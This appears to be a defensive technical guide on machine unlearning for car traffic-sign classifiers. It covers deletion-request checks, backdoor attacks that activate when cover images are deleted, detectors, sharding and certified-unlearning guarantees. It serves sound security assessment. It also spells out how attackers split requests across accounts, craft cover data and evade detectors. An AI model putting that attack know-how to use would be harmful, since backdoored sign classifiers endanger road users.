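Severity depends on speed. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that engineers can estimate the severity of a collision from the change in velocity on impact and from crash statistics. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) treats a collision at 25 mph (40 km/h) as potentially life-threatening and one below 10 mph as low-impact. A shuttle that never exceeds walking pace would therefore get a lower severity score than a faster vehicle for the same misread sign.

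Exposure depends on where the vehicle drives, so a company can sometimes reduce it quickly. When Waymo found that its cars might enter closed motorway construction zones at speed, it restricted motorway driving while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA. That fault was not caused by an attack. A carmaker that doubts its sign classifier could keep driverless cars away from junctions with stop signs, but it couldn't easily do this with cars that customers drive.

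Exposure is harder to judge when there is an attacker, so it is safer to base the score on how often cars meet stop signs of any kind. An engineer might give stop signs with a yellow sticker a low score because they are rare, but someone who has planted a backdoor can put the sticker on a sign at a busy junction.

Controllability is hard to score for driverless cars because nobody aboard can take over and other road users can often do little. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls its use for uncrewed vehicles "potentially problematic". Johansson and Sanfridson argue that the whole rating method doesn't directly suit automated driving, because there are too many situations to list and the system's own decisions affect which hazards it meets. A car that slows down at every junction, for example, would be less exposed to high-speed collisions. They propose setting a maximum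 frequency for each class of consequence instead. For a sign classifier, that would mean estimating how many missed stops per million miles lead to a collision, which requires data on the whole vehicle.

The danger also depends on which wrong label the classifier gives. Gao, Wen and Machida graded the possible confusions between GTSRB classes from 0 (no safety risk) to 2 (may lead to a serious accident). A stop sign read as "speed limit 120" gets a 2. So does a speed limit of 60 read as "stop", since it could make the car brake suddenly. In their safety score, a level 2 error has ten times the weight of a level 1 error, and level 0 errors have no weight. If an otherwise perfect classifier read every stop sign in the test set as "speed limit 120", its safety score would fall to 82.4%, while its accuracy would fall much less.

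The grades need checking before anyone relies on them, though. Gao and colleagues give a 0 to a stop sign read as "danger" or "go right", so a classifier that read all 270 stop signs as "danger" would keep a perfect safety score. A human driver would probably slow down for a danger sign, but a driverless car might cross the junction without stopping.

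## Check each deletion request before acting on it

A company can run five checks on a deletion request before changing the model. All five use ordinary records, such as the training manifest and the request log.

| Check | Mismatched requests | Matched requests |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm who is asking | Doesn't stop them | Stops only requests for other people's records |
| Find the stored record | Stops unrelated images, but not slightly altered copies | Doesn't stop them |
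| Delete by record identifier | Stops them | Doesn't stop them |
| Add up requests from related accounts | Doesn't stop them | Can expose an attack split between accounts |
| Measure each contributor's share of each safety-critical class | Doesn't stop them | Limits large attacks, but not small ones |

Altered copies pose little risk to a company that deletes by identifier. Matched requests are much harder to stop, because a patient attacker's request can pass every check in the table.

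### Confirm the requester and find the record

The company should confirm that the requester controls the account that supplied the data or is the person shown in it. This prevents an impostor from having someone else's images deleted. Some attacks on genuine records, such as AdvUA and UNCLEAN, depend on such deletions. But an identity check doesn't protect against cover data because, as Alam and colleagues point out, any legitimate user can contribute harmful images and later ask for their removal.

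*Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar limit in a privacy attack on federated learning. The attacker sends the server chosen summaries of data and watches how the shared model responds to try to work out what another participant had deleted. Ownership checks can block invented summaries and unauthorized repeats of old messages, but they can't stop an attacker from learning through valid contributions.

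If a company runs the first-order update twice for the same image, it subtracts the image's influence from the sign classifier twice, although the model learned it only once. The request log should therefore mark each deleted record, and the deletion program should reject any further request to delete it.

Finding the record is easy if the manifest links images to accounts, because the company can list everything the requester supplied. It is harder if the requester sends only a photograph. An exact hash changes when a single pixel changes, so the company can use it to detect any altered copy, but it also won't match a copy sent in good faith that a phone or website has compressed again.

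Huang and colleagues used 100 images from CIFAR-10 to test six methods that tolerate small differences between images. Four were perceptual hashes, which give similar codes to images that look alike. The fifth was LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how alike two images look, and the sixth measured the distance between pixel values. The honest requests contained compressed JPEG copies of the original images.

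Each method's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen malicious record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the method rates every malicious record as more suspicious than every honest one.

Most methods scored above 0.7 when the attacker could alter the images freely, but scores often fell well below 0.5 when the attacker kept the alterations small. LPIPS went from highly effective to the weakest method. The scores below 0.5 mean that the malicious copies were closer to the originals than the honest JPEG files were, so a company that accepts ordinary compressed copies would also accept many of the malicious ones.

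### Delete by identifier

The company can avoid this problem by having staff use a submitted photograph only to find the matching record in its own files. The deletion program then receives only the record's identifier, so the altered pixels never reach the model. An assessor can verify this by checking what input the program accepts. If it accepts image files, mismatched requests are still possible.

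Huang and colleagues propose that the company search its stored images for the closest match to the one in the request, and unlearn the stored image. Consecutive frames of one traffic sign look nearly identical, and two drivers may have photographed the same sign, so the search should cover only images that the requester supplied or appears in. If the search finds no match, the company has no training record to remove and should tell the requester so.

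The requester still chooses which genuine records to delete. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten images from the CIFAR-10 training data and removed each set by gradient ascent. The model misclassified 3.8% of the remaining training images after a normal deletion and 30.9% after the worst one.

An attacker would need to own the right ten images and have a way to test thousands of combinations, which a car owner doesn't have. But an honest person could pick a harmful set by chance. Judging by the experiment, this would happen in about one in 3,000 ten-image requests, so a company that used gradient ascent and handled 10,000 of them might see about three.

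### Add up requests from related accounts

An attacker can make a large deletion look small by splitting it across accounts. In Zhang and colleagues' main attack on GTSRB, the attacker supplied 300 planted and 600 cover images. If the attacker used 50 accounts, each would supply only 6 planted and 12 cover images. A request to delete 12 images would look trivial, but the 50 requests together would activate the backdoor.

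The company should keep running totals of requested deletions for groups of accounts that appear to be related. Accounts may be related if they share a device or payment method, upload within the same hour, or photograph the same physical signs. The company should also total each account's requests over time, because an attacker can use one account to send a small request every month.

Related requests can be honest. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, argue that deletion requests should not be expected to be random, since they depend on people's wishes, circumstances and social circles. They give the example of a writers' guild whose members vote to have all their novels removed from a language model. Drivers might do something similar after a news report about the cameras in their cars. A link between accounts is a reason to assess the combined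 effect of their requests, but not to refuse them.

Cianfarani and Cohen also show why the combined effect of deletions matters. In a simple mathematical setting, they prove that requesters who can use knowledge of the whole training set can do more damage than people who decide separately. Requesters can also do more damage if they can watch the model change between deletions than if they must choose everything in advance. In image-classification experiments, Cianfarani and Cohen chose deletions using the Shapley value, an estimate of how much each record contributes to the model's performance. These deletions clearly did more damage than random ones.

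A carmaker can take away some of an attacker's advantage by processing deletion requests together on fixed dates, so that the attacker can't observe the effect of one deletion before choosing the next. Batching doesn't stop attacks that use cover data, because the attacker can choose all the deletions before training begins.

### Measure each contributor's share of critical classes

For every class in which an error could cause a crash, the company should calculate how much of the training data comes from each contributor or group of related accounts:

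share = contributor's images of that sign type ÷ all images of that sign type

The developer should check each contributor's share of each class before training, when it can still limit that share, and again when a deletion request arrives. GTSRB has roughly 800 training images of stop signs. A contributor who supplied 30 images of each of three physical signs would account for 90 of them, or about 11%. That is slightly more than the 10% of airplane pictures that Hu and colleagues' attacker used to ruin recognition of that class. Those 90 images would be only 0.2% of the entire training set, so a limit on each contributor's overall share would not exclude them.

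Counting physical signs as well as images gives a better measure of how much data a deletion would remove. Thirty frames from one approach show the same sign in nearly the same light. If a rare sign type has 210 images of only seven signs, a single deletion can remove a seventh of the model's training data for that type.

Small attacks can stay under any practical limit. Zhang and colleagues' attack on a single picture needed 15 cover images and 5 planted ones. If the picture showed a stop sign, the cover images would make up 1.9% of the stop class, and the mislabelled planted images would count towards another class. A limit low enough to exclude the cover images would also exclude an honest contributor who supplied 30 images of one ordinary stop sign, nearly 4% of the class.

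### Look for images that the model is unsure about

The five checks treat all genuine records alike, whereas a detector is meant to identify cover images from the model's responses to them. Zhang and colleagues built two such detectors, which work before the company retrains the model and don't require knowing the trigger.

The first relies on uncertainty. A well-trained model is usually sure about its own training images. But planted and cover images teach it conflicting lessons, so it may be less sure about the cover images. The detector measures this with the Gini impurity:

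impurity = 1 − Σ p_c²

Here p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c, and Σ adds the squares over all classes. Suppose the model gives an ordinary stop-sign image 0.98 for "stop" and 0.02 for "no entry". The impurity is 1 − (0.9604 + 0.0004), or about 0.04. If it gives a cover image 0.60 for "stop", 0.35 for "speed limit 80" and 0.05 for "no entry", the impurity is about 0.52. A company that set its threshold at 0.30 would accept the first image for deletion and flag the second.

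On GTSRB, the detector worked almost perfectly against the attack on a single picture, with an AUROC of 1.000 for one model and 0.977 for a SISA system with five shards. It was much weaker against the attack that works on any marked sign, with an AUROC of 0.836 for one model and 0.645 for five shards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each sub-model trains on fewer ordinary images but almost as many cover images, so it learns the cover images better and predicts them with more confidence.

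The scores generally rose as the attacker deleted more cover images. After 80% of them were gone, the AUROC was 0.875 with one model and 0.732 with five shards. The early deletions also do less harm. With one model, the attack's success rate was only 22% after half the cover images were gone. A detector that misses the first few requests could therefore still stop the attack if it catches the later ones.

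Zhang and colleagues' other detector needs several sub-models. It calculates the standard deviation of the probabilities they assign to the image's correct label. All the sub-models should recognize an ordinary stop sign, even those that never trained on that image, but their probabilities may vary more for a cover image. For example, probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94 have a standard deviation of about 0.01, while 0.95, 0.60, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.55 have one of about 0.18.

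With five shards, this comparison scored 0.763 on GTSRB, better than the uncertainty detector's 0.645. The score fell from 0.809 with three shards to 0.698 with nine, because sub-models with less training data also disagree more about ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on the single-picture attack, where they expected it to do poorly.

These experiments compared cover images with randomly chosen ordinary ones. Real requests could contain many difficult pictures, such as stop signs at night or half hidden by snow, and a model's predictions may be just as uncertain for those as for cover images. The detectors could then raise far more false alarms than they did in the experiments.

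An attacker can also design cover images that the model learns well. Zhang and colleagues concede that such images would be hard for the uncertainty detector to distinguish. Zhao, Li and colleagues include such a step in their 2026 attack. While preparing the cover images, they penalize any that a substitute model misclassifies, which should also make the real model more confident in classifying them.

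UNCLEAN requests are even harder to detect from the images, because the attacker asks to delete ordinary, unmarked ones. On CIFAR-10, Arazzi and colleagues used this method to raise the attack's success rate from 28.3% to between 78.2% and 92.7%, depending on the unlearning method. A detector that caught these requests by inspecting the images would also have to flag many honest requests. Confirming who supplied the images is more useful here, although the attacker could also have supplied some of them.

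### Remove suspicious influence after the update

Qian and colleagues instead let the request go through. Their defence then uses gradients to look for altered images in the updated training data, and unlearns those it finds. An altered image must pull the model towards the attacker's chosen error, so its gradient should differ from those of other images in its class.

The defence works in four steps:

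1. For each training image, the program computes the gradient of the loss at the updated parameters.
2. Within each class, it groups images whose gradients are similar and finds each group's medoid, the image closest to all the others in the group.
3. It treats isolated medoids, whose gradients are unlike the rest of the class, as likely attack images.
4. It removes their influence with an ordinary unlearning method.

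Qian and colleagues tested the defence on the CIFAR-10 attack that made a SISA system label birds as dogs. When the attacker had altered 10% of the images, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 2.5%. If each rate comes from 40 attempts, as before, successes fell from 39 to 1. This is a large reduction, but the 2.5% figure is imprecise, because one success in 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 13%. The defence also raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 61.2% to 71.1%, because the attack had lowered it so much.

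The defence was more costly on Dogfish, the small collection of dog and fish pictures:

| Images altered | Attack success before → after defence | Accuracy before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 65.0% → 0% | 88.6% → 82.7% |
| 6% | 77.5% → 0% | 88.3% → 82.4% |
| 8% | 97.5% → 0% | 77.2% → 81.5% |
| 10% | 100% → 0% | 79.1% → 80.5% |

These figures are for the first-order update. At the two lower attack rates, the defence reduced accuracy by about six percentage points, although Qian and colleagues write that it retains accuracy. The defence improved accuracy only where the attack had already lowered it. Most updates at a carmaker would involve no attack, so the lower rates better indicate how much accuracy the defence would lose in everyday use. Losing six points on GTSRB would mean about 760 more misread test images, far too many for a defence that runs after every update.

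The defence was designed to find altered images that replace originals in the training set, and a company that deletes by identifier has no such images. Planted images that remain after a cover-data attack might also have unusual gradients, but Qian and colleagues did not test that.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it. Qian and colleagues' attacker already chooses image changes by solving an optimization problem, so a natural way to evade the detector would be to add a penalty for unusual gradients, though this might weaken the attack.

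*InstantForget* (2026) describes a defence that recognizes inputs carrying a backdoor's trigger and resets the model's internal representation of them to a neutral value. In one test, the attacker trained the backdoored model to keep its representation of these inputs close to that of normal ones. The defence still flagged many of the inputs with the trigger, but resetting them no longer changed the wrong answer, and the attack's average success rate was 99.6%. Although this defence inspects the model's inputs rather than deletion requests, the test shows that a company can detect an attack and still fail to repair its effects, so it should test detection and repair separately.

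*FedMUA* (2025) proposes a simple filter for federated learning. Malicious requests tend to produce larger gradient updates, so the server treats any update above the upper quartile as malicious and multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as 0.1 or 0.5. If the server calculates the quartile from the current requests, the filter flags about a quarter of them even when all are honest, and with a factor of 0.1 the server would carry out only a tenth of each flagged deletion. An attacker who knew the rule could also split a large update into smaller ones to stay below the threshold.

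No one has shown that any of these defences can stop an attacker who adapts to them and sends matched requests against a traffic-sign classifier. An assessor shouldn't accept a detector's published score as evidence that it can stop such an attacker.

### Why most flagged requests are honest

Malicious requests are probably rare, which makes even a good detector hard to use. Suppose a carmaker receives 10,000 deletion requests, of which 20 are malicious. Its detector catches 80% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones:

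- It flags 20 × 0.80 = 16 malicious requests and misses 4.
- It flags 9,980 × 0.10 = 998 honest requests.
- Of the 1,014 flagged requests, 16 ÷ 1,014, or about 1.6%, are malicious.

If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each flagged request, the carmaker pays for about 250 hours of work to find 16 attacks. At the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.16% for half of the flagged requests to be malicious.

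Zhang and colleagues' detectors would probably do worse than this example. An AUROC doesn't fix the detection rate at a particular false-alarm rate, but a rough estimate is possible if the scores of cover and ordinary images follow bell curves of equal width. The last column assumes that the detector wrongly flags 10% of ordinary images:

| Detector on GTSRB | AUROC | Cover images caught |
|---|---|---|
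| Uncertainty, one model | 0.836 | about 54% |
| Uncertainty, five shards | 0.645 | about 22% |
| Comparison of five sub-models | 0.763 | about 39% |

On the same assumption, catching 80% would take an AUROC of about 0.93. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of cover and ordinary images. That balance hides how heavily false alarms would outnumber real attacks in practice, though it doesn't bias the AUROC.

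These estimates are for single images, but a request usually contains several. With five shards, averaging the scores of 12 images would raise the uncertainty detector's detection rate from 22% to about 71% if the images were independent. Frames of the same sign are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but it is still a good reason to combine requests from related accounts before running a detector.

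The company can also increase the share of flagged requests that are malicious by running the detector only on requests that involve a large share of a safety-critical class. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 requests meet that criterion, including all 20 malicious ones. The same detector would flag 16 malicious requests and 48 honest ones, so a quarter of the flagged requests would be malicious, and the company could realistically review all 64. But it would miss any attack outside the classes it had chosen, such as one that makes the system mistake ordinary signs for stop signs.

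### What to do with a flagged request

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company could reject a flagged request or carry it out and then scan the model for a backdoor. Rejection is a poor default because, in the example, the company would refuse 998 honest people to stop 16 attacks. Many of those people would have a legal right to deletion even if the detector gave their requests a high score.

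The company can separate the two things that the requester wants. It can erase the stored images promptly while it investigates whether changing the model is safe:

1. **Erase the stored data.** The company deletes the images on its normal schedule. It keeps the record number, sign type, coded source and detector score, as far as the law allows. If it wants to keep an image as evidence, it needs legal advice on whether the exception for legal claims applies.
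2. **Suspend the model update.** The current model stays in use. If the deleted images were cover data, their influence still suppresses the backdoor in that model.
3. **Examine the contributor's remaining data.** Reviewers check every other image from the same account and any related accounts, since the planted images may be among them.
4. **Decide whether to remove more.** If the remaining images look suspicious, the company leaves them all out of training as well. If they look normal, it can go ahead with the update and test the result.

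The suspension must cover ordinary training as well as unlearning, because either can activate a backdoor once the cover images are gone. The training program should therefore exclude all images from a contributor under investigation until the review ends.

Reviewers should look for near-identical images with different labels, which should be rare among honest frames of one sign. A program can search for them. In Zhang and colleagues' attack on a single picture, the attacker's images are all near-copies of that picture, but some have a different label. In their other attack, the images have a white square in the bottom right corner, which is stronger on the cover images than on the planted ones. A reviewer who looked at 50 of these images side by side would probably notice the square, but only if the company hadn't already erased them. The review should therefore begin before the erasure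 deadline where possible.

Visual inspection is much less reliable against Zhao, Li and colleagues' attack, because its marks are faint and differ from image to image, and every label is correct. Images that look clean are therefore weak evidence that the contributor is honest, so removing all of the contributor's data may be safer than trying to find the harmful part.

Removing a suspicious contributor's images can leave gaps in the training data. Twenty of 800 stop-sign images are easy to replace, but 200 may include most of those taken at night or in snow. The company should collect replacements before it trains without the removed images. It should also watch for attackers who make an honest contributor's account look suspicious to get useful images removed.

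A suspension can't last indefinitely, because the GDPR normally gives a company one month to act on a request, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous. If the law requires the model to change and the investigation isn't finished by the deadline, the company can retrain the model without any of the contributor's images. This carries out the requested deletion and also removes planted images from the same source. It doesn't remove planted images that the attacker supplied through another account if the company never linked that account to the first.

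## Choose how to remove the data from the model

For most traffic-sign classifiers, the best choice is probably to keep personal data out of the training set where possible and, once a deletion request has passed the checks, to retrain from scratch without the deleted data for the next scheduled release. Faster methods mainly save computing time, and none of them makes the updated model safe.

### Why a perfect deletion can still be dangerous

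Exact unlearning produces the model that the company would have had without the deleted data. The company has run its safety tests only on the model trained on all the data, so the results may not hold for the new one.

In Zhang and colleagues' main attack on GTSRB, full retraining activated the backdoor. The retraining was done correctly, and the resulting model meets the definition of unlearning.

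A certificate of deletion has the same limitation. Certified unlearning methods come with a proof that the updated model is statistically close to a retrained one. Marchant and colleagues give a standard definition, which must hold for every set T of possible models:

P(updated model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

It must also hold with the two models swapped. ε and δ are small numbers that the company chooses, and smaller values mean a closer match.

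T could be the set of all models that misread a stop sign with a yellow sticker. Suppose planted images give a retrained model a 90% chance of being in T, and the certificate has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. Swapping the two models in the formula shows that the updated model's chance of being in T is at least (0.9 − 0.00001) ÷ e^0.1, or about 81%. The certificate is valid, and it implies that the updated model is probably unsafe. It would be reassuring only if the company knew that the retrained model was safe, and the company would normally have to train that model to find out.

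Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, point out that existing certificates mostly limit the distance between two models' parameters, which doesn't directly limit how much their predictions differ. They propose certifying predictions instead. A prediction is "certified stable" if removing any n training records would leave the label unchanged, and "certified correct" if the label is also right. A misreading of a stop sign could therefore be certified stable.

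Their method tracks the range of values each parameter could reach during training, then checks whether any values in those ranges would change the label. It assumes that the starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings stay the same. The tightest version took 54 minutes for a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, whereas sign classifiers have millions of parameters. A faster version took two seconds but gave ranges about 22 times as wide.

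Perfect retraining can also fail to protect the privacy of people whose data remain, although it protects those whose data the company deletes. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset just by requesting deletions.

### How the methods compare

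The first table compares the methods when every request is honest:

| Method | Computing work | Match with a retrained model | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep personal data out of training | None | Not needed | Little or none |
| Full retraining for each release | One training run per release | Exact | None from the method itself |
| SISA | Retrains the affected sub-models | Exact, unless requesters react to earlier updates | Falls as the number of shards grows |
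| Approximate update | A small fraction of a training run | No guarantee for deep networks | Can fall by several points |
| Certified update | Small until errors build up | Within a proven limit | Usually falls because of added noise |

The second table covers malicious requests:

| Method | Altered copies | Deletion of cover data | Requests meant to slow deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep personal data out of training | Don't reach the model | Doesn't happen, so the backdoor stays suppressed | No effect |
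| Full retraining for each release | Harmless if the company deletes its own originals | Activates the backdoor | No effect |
| SISA | Harmless if the company deletes its own originals | Activates the backdoor, but the attacker needs more images | Can make most sub-models retrain |
| Approximate update | Can steer the update | Often activates the backdoor | Little effect if the number of steps is fixed |
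| Certified update | Outside the certificate, which covers only real training records | Activates the backdoor if retraining would | Can trigger frequent retraining |

The speed of the removal method matters less because the company has to test the new model before it reaches customers' cars, whichever method it uses. If testing takes two weeks, cutting the update from a day to a second barely shortens the wait.

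### Keep personal data out of the training set

Training only on bare sign crops, with any face or number plate blurred, lets the company erase a customer's recording without changing the model. This also prevents the second step of a cover-data attack, because the cover images stay in the training set with the planted ones and keep the backdoor suppressed. If the company later finds the planted images, it can remove them along with the cover images. But the method doesn't stop ordinary data poisoning, which doesn't require a deletion.

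Anonymisation can also damage the training data. Some warning signs show human figures, which a blurring program could mistake for pedestrians. Engineers should compare sample crops of every sign type before and after blurring.

Training on fewer records also reduces the number of requests that affect the model. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) describes an exact method for linear classifiers that selects only some of the records for learning. A system that stores less can process deletions more efficiently. However, each selected record probably has more influence on the model, so an attacker who knew which ones it used could do more damage with fewer deletions.

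### Retrain from scratch for a scheduled release

Periodic retraining can be quick for a classifier of cropped signs, which is a small model. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) trained 50 networks on separate fiftieths of GTSRB. Each took 2.64 minutes on one graphics processor, so all 50 took a little over two hours. Li, Zhou and colleagues consider periodic retraining too slow and expensive for real-world use, which may be true of very large models. A carmaker's own model may also take much longer to train, but if the company trains a new one for every release anyway, leaving out the deleted records adds almost no time or expense.

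A monthly release schedule roughly fits the GDPR's normal one-month limit. A quarterly schedule fits only when the company can justify an extension, so the company may need an extra release for some requests.

Processing requests in batches removes most of SISA's computing advantage. With 20 shards and 100 randomly placed deletions, the expected number of affected shards is 20 × (1 − 0.95^100), or 19.9. Almost every sub-model then has to be retrained, usually from an early slice.

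Batching also has a disadvantage for honest people. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of Bob, who checks a language model before its final release, finds that it doesn't reproduce his personal information, and decides not to request deletion. The company then processes everyone else's requests together, and the final model reproduces Bob's information. Regular releases would at least let someone like Bob request deletion before the next release.

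### Divide the training data into shards

Sharding makes a cover-data attack more expensive because the attacker has to influence a majority of the sub-models. Zhang and colleagues measured how many images their main attack needed on GTSRB to reach similar success rates:

| Sub-models | Planted images | Cover images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 600 | 96.48% |
| 3 | 600 | 1,100 | 96.32% |
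| 5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 95.76% |
| 7 | 1,300 | 2,500 | 95.60% |
| 9 | 1,500 | 2,800 | 94.96% |

With nine sub-models, the attacker needed 4.8 times as many images as with one. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower, or about 190 more misread test images. That is a large loss of accuracy for a defence that an attacker can overcome by supplying more data. Sharding also makes cover images harder to detect.

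Sharding gives even less protection against the attack on a single picture. That attack needed 20 images with one model and 45 with nine, which one person could still supply. Dividing each shard into slices made little difference. With nine slices instead of one, the attacker needed the same number of planted images on most datasets, but more cover images.

SISA has another weakness if an attacker can watch the model change. Cianfarani and Cohen cite work by Gupta and colleagues, who showed that SISA's unlearning guarantee fails when requesters choose deletions in response to earlier updates. An invented example shows how this can happen:

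1. Five sub-models vote on a faded stop sign. Each has a 20% chance of misreading it every time it trains, so a newly trained system gets the sign wrong about 6% of the time.
2. An attacker sees which sub-models read the sign correctly and requests the deletion of one record from each of their shards.
3. Those sub-models retrain, and each has another 20% chance of misreading the sign. The attacker leaves alone any that now get it wrong.
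4. After up to five rounds of this, the majority is wrong about 88% of the time.

The attacker has deleted at most 25 ordinary records, and every retraining was correct. Full retraining would bring the risk back to about 6%, because all five sub-models would be retrained from scratch. An outsider is unlikely to know which shard holds a record or to see each sub-model's answer, but an employee might. *How Secure is Forgetting?*, a 2025 review of attacks on unlearning, reports that differential privacy can reduce this kind of threat by limiting how much information leaks from the model.

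### What voting can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues measured one attack, whereas Levine and Feizi proved a limit on what any attack can do. Levine and Feizi's method assigns each training image to one sub-model by a fixed rule that depends only on the image and its label. Adding or deleting one image therefore affects one sub-model and changes at most one vote.

Suppose 100 sub-models vote on a sign, with 60 for "stop" and 40 for "speed limit 80". If an attacker changes nine votes, "stop" still wins by 51 to 49. Changing ten can produce a 50–50 tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, and in GTSRB the speed limits come before the stop sign. The tie would therefore go to "speed limit 80", so the guarantee for this picture covers nine changes. In general:

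guaranteed changes = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

If ties go to the runner-up, subtract one from the difference before dividing.

The guarantee covers any combination of insertions and deletions up to that number, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Replacing an image with an altered copy counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered copies. Training must also be reproducible, so Levine and Feizi sort the images and fix the random numbers for each sub-model.

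The guarantee applies to one picture at a time. If the camera sees the same sign from another angle, the votes may be closer. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a misreading that wins by 60 votes to 40 has the same protection as a correct reading with that margin.

This protection greatly reduces accuracy on GTSRB. With 50 sub-models, Levine and Feizi's system was 89.20% accurate, misreading about 1,360 test images. Each sub-model had only about 780 training images, perhaps 16 of them stop signs. With 100 sub-models, accuracy fell to 55.90%, far too low for a car. A carmaker with a million images could give each of 100 sub-models 10,000, so it might lose much less accuracy. But the car would have to run every sub-model on every frame.

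Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report how many GTSRB test images the 50-model system classifies correctly with a guarantee:

| Insertions and deletions | Test images correct and guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 85.09% |
| Up to 5 | 82.32% |
| Up to 10 | 74.15% |
| Up to 15 | 64.14% |
| Up to 24 | 14.27% |

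These figures limit how well Zhang and colleagues' attack on a single picture can work. Once the company has deleted the cover images, the training set differs from a clean one only by the five planted images, so at least 82.32% of the test images would still get the right label, whichever cover images the attacker had used. With one network, the attack succeeded every time.

The main attack leaves 300 planted images behind, far too many for this guarantee, which can never cover more than 25 changes with 50 sub-models. The published figures are also for unmarked images, so they don't cover a stop sign with a sticker on it.

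A company could extend the same principle by assigning all of a contributor's images to the same shard. If a contributor deleted 90 stop-sign images that had been randomly assigned, about 42 of the 50 sub-models would change. If those images were all in one shard, only one sub-model would change, and the guarantee would be measured in contributors instead of images. An attacker with many accounts could still reach many shards, so the company should assign related accounts to the same shard.

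Later methods improve the guarantee slightly. Wang, Levine and Feizi let the sub-models' training sets overlap, which raised the guaranteed share on GTSRB by up to 4.77 points without reducing accuracy. But this needed up to 32 times as many sub-models, and one deletion could mean retraining 32 of them. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes, which raised the guaranteed share on GTSRB by up to another 3.54 points. In some cases it did better than the overlapping method with about 1/32 as much training.

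Levine and Feizi also describe a version with 97.09% accuracy on GTSRB. It guarantees predictions only against changed labels, because all the sub-models share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. Deleting one image could therefore affect every vote, so an assessor shouldn't accept this version's figures as evidence of protection against deletion requests.

### Adjust the weights directly

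An approximate update is the quickest way to change the model, but it may reduce accuracy and exposes the model to altered copies. A carmaker that can retrain for its next release has little reason to accept these risks.

Certified methods add random noise to hide any remaining influence of the deleted data. The first ones worked only for simple models. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that some later methods needed a limit on how sharply the loss could curve, which is hard to calculate for a modern network. Its own method avoids needing this limit by continuing to train the model while adding noise at each step.

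The noise usually lowers accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) proposes dividing the parameters into blocks and adding noise to one block at a time to reduce this drop. *SoK* (2026), an overview of unlearning research, describes other methods for deep networks that estimate the curvature of the loss function. The guarantees of some of these methods hold only with a stated probability.

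*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the amount of noise to each record, so deleting an unimportant image requires less noise. The full proof for noisy training covers only ridge regression, a simple linear method. Extending it to deep networks remains an open problem, so the experiments trained only a network's last layer.

A carmaker could use the same design by training the main part of the classifier on images from its own test cars and using customers' images only for the last layer. Deleting a customer's images would then change far fewer parameters, but this wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because the last layer still determines the label.

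### Requests designed to make deletion slow

*Hard to Forget*, a paper by Marchant and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2022, describes crafted records that use up a certified method's error allowance, so the company has to retrain more often. For a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, the company could normally make 132 quick updates before retraining, but only about eight under attack. Across four datasets, the number of quick updates fell by 67% to 94%.

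If retraining takes 1,000 times as much work as a quick update, the attack raises the average work per deletion from about 8.5 quick updates' worth to about 110, or 13 times as much. The model's accuracy was 95.4% with or without the attack, so accuracy tests wouldn't reveal it. The attack worked just as well when the attacker prepared the records using similar data instead of the company's own.

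The company can make the model less sensitive to individual records by using stronger regularisation, which keeps the weights small. In one comparison, this raised the number of quick updates under attack from 8 to 512 but lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 92.0%. The attack can't slow down methods that always run a fixed number of steps. However, Marchant and colleagues warn that with these methods, the crafted records might prevent proper erasure or leave the model in an unpredictable state.

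SISA could have a similar problem, since an attacker whose records are spread across many shards can force the company to retrain many sub-models. Scheduled full retraining avoids this, because the company trains once per release no matter how many requests arrive.

### Check that the deletion took place

A company might claim to have removed someone's data without doing so, perhaps to save computing time. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe a way for contributors to check. A contributor adds a hidden mark to their own images so that the model learns to give a chosen wrong label to images that carry the mark. After the company reports the deletion, the contributor tests the model on marked images. If it still gives the wrong label, the company probably did not remove the data's influence from the model.

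The company can easily detect simple marks, such as a few altered pixels, and might remove only their effect. For traffic signs, a more serious problem is that this check is itself a backdoor attack. A customer who wanted only to protect their privacy would put a working backdoor into every car that installed the model. Carmakers should prohibit this check and offer customers other evidence that their data has been removed.

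The check can also fail when the company has done everything correctly. In one experiment, *Data Duplication* (2025) retrained a CIFAR-10 model from scratch without the requested images, yet the mark still worked on 99.6% of them because duplicates had stayed in the training set. Something similar could happen by accident with road signs. Several drivers may photograph the same sign, so a model may still recognize a deleted image because it learned from someone else's picture.

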